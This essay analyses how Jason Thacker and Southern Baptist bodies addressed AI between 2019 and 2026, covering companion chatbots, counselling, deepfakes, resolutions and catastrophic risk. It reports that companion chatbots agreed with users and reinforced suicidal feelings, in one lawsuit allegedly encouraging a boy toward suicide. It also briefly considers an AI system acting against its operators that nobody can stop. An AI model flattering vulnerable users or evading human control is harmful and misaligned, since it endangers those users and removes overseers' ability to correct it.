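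AFA, the website of the conservative American Family Association, cites research involving MIT that found frequent daily chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and less contact with other people. This fits both the displacement theory and the opposite explanation, that lonely people talk to chatbots more because they have fewer people to talk to. Both could be true of the same person.

There is some evidence that imitating human conversation can help people connect with one another. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a chatbot called Noora. They became better at showing empathy, and the improvement carried over to their dealings with real people. Noora's designers intended it for practice rather than friendship, so the study is of little use for judging companion chatbots. It does show that the imitation is not harmful in itself.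 Noora also seems to pass the ERLC team's own test, that AI should "strengthen human-to-human connectivity".

Sara Megan Kay, who calls a chatbot named Jack her husband, told Axios that people like her are "lonely, not stupid" and know what they are getting into. The ERLC team writes of people "caught in the lies of these tools", which doesn't describe Kay. But the team's argument doesn't depend on deception, because someone who knows a companion is a machine can still find it easier to be with than other people, and so spend less time with them.

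The hardest objection to the advice in the fourth scenario is that without a chatbot, the woman may get no help at all. The team answers that her church should help her, which is a good answer if it has people with the time and competence to care for her. But she looked for a chatbot because there were not enough counsellors, and the team grants that many situations require a professional. Ordinary church members cannot treat severe depression while she waits for one. Many other people have no church to ask. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that one in eight adolescents and young adults uses AI chatbots for mental health advice, and some of them presumably have nobody better to turn to.

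For such a person, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and nothing, and the argument about embodied community does not settle which is better. The team allows a church to use machine translation until it can find a bilingual leader, so it accepts in principle that an inferior substitute may be better than none. Why would the same principle not apply to chatbot companions?

The best reply is that counselling by chatbot is more dangerous than translation, because a native speaker can correct a bad translation, while a person in distress may be alone with bad advice. Frances and Noorily write that companion chatbots tend to agree with their users and so may reinforce psychotic beliefs, eating disorders and suicidal feelings. They mention a wrongful-death lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy and say his chatbot had encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses. The company, Character.AI,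 settled several suits by families in January 2026. These cases justify great caution, but they concern a companion app, and a counselling service with professionals supervising its chatbot may be safer. The pastor could reasonably ask who reads the conversations and what happens in an emergency. If the answers were good and the need was real, a short period of use alongside care from the church would be hard to condemn on the team's own principles, though the team itself does not go that far.

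The twelfth scenario is more urgent. A teenage boy has been withdrawing from other people and talking to a chatbot because he is lonely. His parents think he is becoming attached to it, and in his chat history they have found discussions of sexuality and self-harm. The ERLC team tells parents in this position to:

- talk to him honestly about the chatbot and what it is doing to him;
- share access to his devices and accounts;
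- get professional help as needed;
- use whatever parental controls exist, both to see the conversations and to limit them;
- keep supporting him afterwards, with help from a church that invests in its young people.

The team says that parents "cannot simply ban" these systems, though they may need to in particular cases. Events at Character.AI support this. When the company capped the time users under 18 could spend and ended their open-ended chats, young people filled online forums with grief at losing, as Psychiatric Times quotes them, "the only 'person' who listens". Removing the companion leaves the loneliness in place and may make it worse for a while. The team also concedes to the boy that he may find a chatbot easier than people because it *is* easier. Parents probably won't convince him that the chatbot is no good at listening.

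The order of the advice is less satisfactory. The team lists professional help after conversation and shared access, and qualifies it with "as needed". When a child has been discussing self-harm, the parents need that help at once, without waiting to see how the conversation about technology goes.

In Article 6 of the 2019 Statement, Thacker and the other signers denied that the pursuit of sexual pleasure could justify developing or using AI, and said that AI should not "intrude upon or substitute for" sex between husband and wife. This rules out an AI lover for anyone, married or single. It gives no guidance about a chatbot that is only a friend, which the later argument about community addresses.

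### Faked media

Thacker has said little about deepfakes, realistic video or audio that AI has fabricated or altered, and his remarks are general. He told The Alabama Baptist that they can harm how people view themselves and others, and make people question "some of the most basic aspects of what is true". He said the aim of a deepfake was to "present an alternate reality and sow discord in our society". The first point is sound, because people who know that any video might be fake may stop believing genuine ones. The second is too broad, because the film-maker Jordan Peele made a fake video of Barack Obama in 2018, which an ERLC explainer from around the start of 2019 describes, and then revealed the trick himself.

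The 2019 Statement addresses the subject in one sentence of Article 8, where the signers say that people should not employ AI to "distort truth through the use of generative applications". They wrote this more than three years before ChatGPT but gave it little emphasis. The sentence comes near the end of an article on data and privacy, and the ERLC's summary at the time, *What just happened?*, quoted other lines from that article but not this one.

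The signers condemn distortion but not generation itself, which leaves room for a cartoon, a film effect or an openly labelled imitation. They don't say who should decide what counts as distortion. That matters because they also condemn the use of AI to suppress free expression, in Article 9, and a system that removes false videos will sometimes remove true ones.

In the tenth scenario, the ERLC team considers who decides what is false. Some church members complain that another member is posting AI-generated falsehoods about a public official. They have tried to correct him, but he insists the material is real. The team tells the pastor to start with the people complaining. With the elders or deacons, he should find out how they know the posts are false, because people also use the word "misinformation" to discredit things they dislike. He should go to the man only after that, humbly and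 with questions.

This is sensible and fair to the accused, but the pastor still has to find out whether the video is fake, and the team doesn't explain how. The Alabama Baptist suggests checking whether the eyes reflect the surroundings and whether the movements look natural. Such advice goes out of date as fakes improve, and the ERLC's explainer had already warned that detection would become "next to impossible". In the same article, Walker makes a more durable suggestion, which is to check whether the source spreads gossip and has misrepresented facts before.

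The team distinguishes misinformation, which people spread without meaning to deceive, from disinformation, which they spread deliberately. The man in the scenario seems to be spreading misinformation, since he believes what he posts. The team also says that Christians should not share online what they would not share face to face, and that churches may have to discipline members who show "blatant disregard" for righteous conduct online. The face-to-face test will not help much with this man, who would repeat the story in person because he thinks it is true. His fault, if he has one, is that he keeps posting it without checking, even after people he has reason to trust have told him it is false. The pastor could ask him to stop until they have looked into it together.

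## Whether Thacker's position changed between 2019 and 2026

Thacker's main convictions about AI were the same in 2026 as in 2019, but the danger he talked about most had changed. In 2019 he and his fellow drafters worried mainly that people would give machines a status or an authority that belongs to human beings. By 2026 he was at least as worried about what happens to people who let machines do their work. Part of that shift came before ChatGPT. The 2023 Resolution expresses some of each concern.

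### The 2023 Resolution

SBC messengers adopted "On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" at their annual meeting in New Orleans in June 2023. Richard Land, who led the ERLC until 2013, described the vote as overwhelming in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). He added that resolutions are not binding but are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023) reports an ERLC spokesperson's claim that no national denomination had adopted such a resolution before.

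The Committee on Resolutions, which presents resolutions to the messengers, had debated whether the time was right. Its vice chair, Kristen Ferguson, told Baptist Press (2023) that the popularity of generative AI over the previous six months had decided the matter.

The official text, the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, has nine clauses of reasons and seven of resolutions. Among the reasons are that people make technology with gifts from God, that tools come with values and "shape us in subtle, yet meaningful ways", and that companies often build them merely for profit and efficiency. The most distinctive is that AI challenges false ideas of humanity, which people often base "merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". The messengers then resolved to:

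1. engage AI from "eschatological hope" (hope that rests on how God will bring history to its end) and avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection";
2. affirm that Scripture is more than sufficient for the ethical questions AI raises;
3. state that people's value does not depend on what they do or contribute, and that human dignity must be central to any rules for AI;
4. shape these technologies actively instead of responding after they have affected churches;
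5. call on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use them with great care;
6. encourage users to be honest and transparent, and never to deceive others wilfully or exploit them for unjust gain or power;
7. confess that God alone can create life and that no technology will usurp his sovereignty.

The fourth resolution repeats, in nearly the same words, an aim from the preamble of the 2019 Statement. That aim was already a little late by 2023, since the committee acted because AI had reached the churches. Only the sixth resolution tells ordinary users how to behave. A pastor wondering whether to use ChatGPT for a sermon would learn little from it except that he must be honest.

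Thacker advised on the resolution, but there is no good evidence that he drafted it. Baptist Press identifies him as a consultant to the committee, and he spoke at its press conference after the vote. That was probably not unusual, because Land recalls that the ERLC worked closely with the committee every year in his time. The ERLC's president, Brent Leatherwood, credited the committee with "crafting" the text. A Maryland state convention document, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), credits the same text to Keith Myer, a pastor in Salisbury. Myer may have written it and sent it in, or the convention may have printed the final version under his name because he first proposed it.

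Some of the phrasing does resemble Thacker's. The messengers speak of tasks "once reserved for humanity", a phrase he had used around 2020 in SBTS's *2 things to know about AI and the church*. They also use "ontological status", the central term in his 2024 article. He may have supplied both phrases, though Myer or a committee member could have picked up the first from his earlier writing.

### Convictions that stayed the same

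In 2019 the signers denied that a person's worth can be reduced to their economic contribution. Thacker made the same point to business leaders in January 2023, when he objected in *Ethics in the age of AI* to a society that treats people's dignity as a function of what they contribute. The ERLC team repeated the point in 2025, as did the Brentwood drafters in 2026. The view of machines has also stayed the same. The 2019 signers held that technology is incapable of moral agency, and the Brentwood drafters say that AI tools "are not moral subjects".

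Thacker has also consistently advised against fear and uncritical enthusiasm. "I don't fear AI", he said in the ERLC press release for *The Age of AI* in March 2020. He feared instead that Christians would accept "the lie that we are nothing more than machines" and expect AI to bring about a utopia. The warnings against enthusiasm have since become more pointed. In 2025 the ERLC team complained of an "uncritical rush to adopt as much AI as possible".

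His explanation of what makes people distinctive did develop. In the first chapter of *The Age of AI*, he points largely to the work God gave people and the minds they do it with. Beavers build dams and cathedral termites build homes fifteen feet tall, he writes, but neither can compare with human designers. He did not make human worth depend on such abilities, but the comparison becomes awkward once machines can design things too. By early 2023 he was arguing from human status instead. The Brentwood document includes both ideas. It says people express the image of God through their rational, relational and representative capacities, but their worth does not come from what they do. This is the clearest advance in Thacker's own thinking.

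### What "not neutral" means

In the 2019 Statement, the signers deny that "the use of AI" is morally neutral. Read strictly, this means only that people can use AI well or badly, and someone who considers AI a mere tool could accept that. Later texts make a stronger claim about the tool itself.

| Text | Whose wording | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 Statement | Thacker and other drafters | The use of AI is not morally neutral |
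| *The Age of AI* (2020) | Thacker | Technology is not morally neutral, because using it changes us |
| *Ethics in the age of AI* (January 2023) | Thacker | Technology is "more than simply a tool" and forms its users |
| 2023 Resolution | Committee on Resolutions, with Thacker as consultant | People design tools with "distinct values and purposes", and the tools shape us |
| 2025 guide | ERLC research team | AI carries the culture's values and presses users towards efficiency and convenience |
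| Brentwood Statement (2026) | Thacker as principal drafter | All tools "reflect and push the values of their creators" and of the culture |

A pastor who uses AI for a good purpose and gets a good result has little more to worry about under the 2019 wording. Under the later wording, he also has to consider how the habit affects him, because a tool built for speed may make him impatient with work that ought to be slow.

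Thacker's apparent reversal on whether technology is more than a tool comes from using the phrase in two senses. In his 2020 book, he warned readers against treating technology "as more than a tool", by which he meant giving a machine a value close to a person's. He still opposes that. In a January 2023 essay, he wrote that technology *is* more than simply a tool, meaning that tools form the people who use them. He had already made part of this point in the book, where he says that technology changes its users and that they must understand "the worldviews behind" their tools. He later added that technology pushes people towards efficiency.

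ChatGPT did not cause this change, since Thacker had evidently worked out the stronger claim before ChatGPT was released. The January 2023 essay never mentions it, and he had consulted his online sources by September 2022. The chatbot he mentions, in a note, is LaMDA, which a Google engineer had claimed was conscious. He refers readers to Ellul and to his own *The Digital Public Square* (2023) on technology's drive towards efficiency, and to *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* (2022) on its effect on how people see God and themselves.

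Committee drafting may explain why the 2019 wording is weaker. A text that dozens of people must sign tends to keep to what they all accept, and Thacker's book, published only eleven months later, goes further. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University told Christianity Today at the time that more would need to be said about how technologies alter people's understanding of themselves.

The only sign that Thacker may have revised *The Age of AI* after ChatGPT's release is the ERLC team's reading list, which dates the book to 2024. That date could be a reprint's, or it could be a mistake, since the list gives the same publisher and year for a book by John Lennox. The listing is not reliable evidence that he changed his mind.

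The stronger claim, that every tool carries values, is not enough by itself to identify which tools to avoid, because it applies even to a hoe. For that, Thacker also needs a view about which kinds of work people ought to do slowly and for themselves.

### From accountability to formation

The 2019 signers affirmed AI as an aid to moral decision-making and, in Article 5, hoped people would use it to identify and remove bias in human decisions. Neither point reappears in the six principles of the 2025 guide or in the Brentwood Statement, which describes what ministers lose by outsourcing their work.

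The two positions are compatible, because the 2019 signers also refused to let people hand over their responsibility. But the positions concern different failures. A hospital ethics committee would satisfy the 2019 Statement if it asked an AI system for advice, weighed it and took responsibility for the decision. If the members did this for ten years and lost the ability to think a case through, they would have suffered the kind of loss that the later drafters fear, even if every decision was correct.

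Changes in the technology explain much of the shift. In 2019 the signers described AI as a tool that excels at "processing data and making determinations", which fits a program that reads medical scans and gives a doctor results to consider. A chatbot can write an entire essay or sermon, which lets its user avoid thinking the subject through.

Before ChatGPT, Thacker already believed that technology forms people, but he applied the idea to other problems. In the January 2023 essay he writes mainly about automation and privacy. He cites a figure of 3.36 million American truck drivers and asks what would happen to their families and communities if autonomous vehicles took their jobs. "Some jobs will be replaced, others augmented", he predicts. By 2025 the ERLC team had turned the distinction between "replaced" and "augmented" into a moral rule.

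Nobody has withdrawn the 2019 affirmation. The ERLC team reprinted the whole 2019 statement in 2025, and Lifeway's Brentwood Statement states an intention to build on it. The reprint does not prove that Thacker still agrees with every sentence, but if he had come to think that AI should play no part in moral reasoning, the Brentwood Statement was an obvious place to say so.

### From public policy to ministry

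Four of the twelve articles in the 2019 Statement concern medicine, security, war and public policy. In the article on war, the signers require human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI substantially enables. The Brentwood drafters deal with preaching, counselling, missions and church administration, and do not address medicine, security, war or public policy.

The 2025 guide is also mainly about church life. An exception is its eleventh scenario, in which a business executive, a communications professional and a school principal feel pressure to bring more AI into their workplaces. The ERLC team advises them to talk openly with their employers, to ask whether they should adopt a system as well as whether they can, and to push back when efficiency turns people into "cogs in a wheel". The advice does not cover what they owe colleagues whose jobs disappear. The 2019 signers had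 at least said that the church must help care for people who lose their jobs.

Most of this change is explained by the intended readers. The Brentwood drafters set out to write for ministers, and Thacker continued to discuss regulation after ChatGPT. Committee drafting explains less of the change, though it may explain why the 2023 Resolution is so general. David Sons, the committee's chairman, said in Baptist Press' *Sons to lead 2023 Committee on Resolutions* (2023) that the process works best when a resolution represents "the broadest swath of Southern Baptist opinion".

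Thacker had also addressed pastors before ChatGPT. In his article for SBTS, he advised them to read about subjects like technology for 15 to 30 minutes a week and to preach about human dignity. He assumed then that pastors would be helping church members think about AI they had encountered elsewhere, but after ChatGPT, pastors were often using AI themselves.

### Limits of the machines

Some of Thacker's reasons for caution depend on how well AI systems work, and these have become outdated fastest. In his early 2023 interview with ChurchLeaders, he said that systems like ChatGPT falsified information and misapplied concepts, and that they were "currently limited to producing at best entry level and/or basic material".

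That description no longer fits. In his 2025 foreword to the ERLC guide, RaShan Frost wrote that AI routinely does things people once treated as marks of human intelligence, including reasoning and solving problems. But in June 2026 the Lifeway drafters still warned that AI systems "routinely make mistakes" and might leave out critical details.

Thacker qualified his claim with "currently", and his advice to check what a chatbot produces is still good. The ERLC team's claims that AI is incompetent with Scripture and that its summaries are untrustworthy are less qualified, and so easier to challenge.

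The arguments from formation and personhood do not weaken as AI improves. A student who reads a perfect summary has still not practised reading the book, and a chatbot that gives excellent advice is still not a member of a church. The 2019 signers expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities", so their position never depended on its limitations.

Better AI makes one part of the argument about sermons harder to defend, the ERLC team's claim that a congregation "inevitably suffers" if the pastor skips his own study. The claim was easy to believe when generated sermons were bland and unreliable. If a system can write a clearer and more accurate sermon than a tired pastor, the congregation may also gain something. The team could reply that church members need a pastor whom Scripture has changed, on weekdays as well as Sundays. That is plausible, but it concerns the pastor's character over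 many years, and one weak sermon he wrote himself will not prove it.

### Catastrophic risk

Thacker has said little about losing control of AI, and he has usually raised the subject as a way into another topic. He begins *The Age of AI* by saying that when he mentions AI, people think of science fiction, such as robots "plotting to enslave humanity", and then turns to the systems already in their homes. In the SBTS article he mentions "fearful dystopian tales" about technology taking over civilisation. At the 2023 press conference he acknowledged that new systems could cause fear and even panic, but thought that people who focus on the big fears may overlook the deeper question of what it means to be human.

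His main answer to such fears is God's sovereignty. The 2019 signers say that nothing people create can thwart God's plan for creation, and the later texts contain similar assurances. These may comfort a believer, but they do not rule out a disaster caused by AI. Christians believe that God was sovereign during the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI development needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, and belief in God's sovereignty does not provide one.

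Two rules in the 2019 Statement bear indirectly on the problem of an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can stop. The signers require human oversight of lethal force, and they deny that anyone should delegate governing authority to AI. Both rules assume that people will remain able to choose what they delegate, so neither covers such a system. Thacker came closer to the subject on the March 2023 podcast, when he called the competitive pressure to build AI "quite daunting", but he was talking about companies and countries that cannot stop building it rather than about uncontrollable machines.

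Other evangelicals have spoken more directly. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* describes a 2025 letter in which Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, two ministers who had supported Trump, warned of peril as developers approach artificial general intelligence. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, shared the letter with journalists. Thacker's theology gives him no reason to reject such a warning. If every human life has full worth, even a small chance that AI will kill a great many people is morally serious.
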